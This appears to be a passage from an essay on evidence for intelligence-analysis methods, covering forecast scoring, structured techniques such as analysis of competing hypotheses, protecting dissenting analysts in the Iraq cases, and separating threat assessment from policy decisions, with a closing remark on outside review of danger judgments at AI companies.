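Scoring forecasts is best supported by evidence. Besides the Canadian studies, Mandel and Tetlock cite forecasting tournaments funded by American intelligence, in which researchers made predictions more accurate by adjusting for underconfidence. They also cite long-standing research showing that averaging several people's estimates reduces error. These methods make probability estimates more accurate when there are many forecasts to learn from. For a single secret program, they help mostly indirectly, through better-trained analysts.

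Structured techniques such as Heuer and Pherson's test for indicators have less evidence behind them than their popularity suggests. A 2004 American law required agencies to use such techniques, but Mandel and Tetlock argue that the techniques spread because influential people endorsed them. When others suggested testing his method of comparing hypotheses, Heuer replied that common sense was enough to show that it was useful. In one experiment that Mandel and Tetlock describe, analysts trained in the method gave less consistent probabilities than colleagues without the training. That result counts against the more encouraging experiment that Grabo's book cites.

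The mathematics behind the test is still sound, but analysts apply it differently. Some rate how likely the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true, and others rate how likely the hypothesis is given the evidence. A technique can also survive without improving accuracy because it protects its users, who can say after a mistake that they followed the approved procedure.

The evidence for protecting dissent is mostly historical. The 2005 commission on Iraq found that CIA analysts who pressed for a reassessment of Curveball had to leave their unit, and they were right about him. The State Department's analysts, who worked outside the CIA, could put their doubts about Iraq's nuclear program into the 2002 estimate. Inquiries focus on dissenters who turned out to be right, so these cases are no guide to how often dissenters are right. But they show that punishing dissent can prolong an error,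 and letting analysts record an objection has little downside.

Tetlock and Mellers also want to separate judging a threat from deciding how to respond. Analysts would estimate the probability, and elected leaders would decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid a miss. Leaders who considered even a 1 percent risk intolerable could defend that view in public, but they could not press analysts to call the threat more likely. This separation would have helped with the British assessments of Iraqi plague, which mixed a reasonable precaution with a factual claim. The argument is convincing but rests more on logic than on tests. Proctor's research suggests that warning also depends on persuasion and a close relationship with policymakers, so analysts who only deliver a number may find that nobody acts on it.

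The case for separating these roles is probably strongest at AI companies, where the same company now searches its records, judges whether a user is dangerous, decides whom to tell and bears the commercial cost of telling them. A confidential outside review of serious cases would take at least the judgment about danger away from people whose employer has money at stake.
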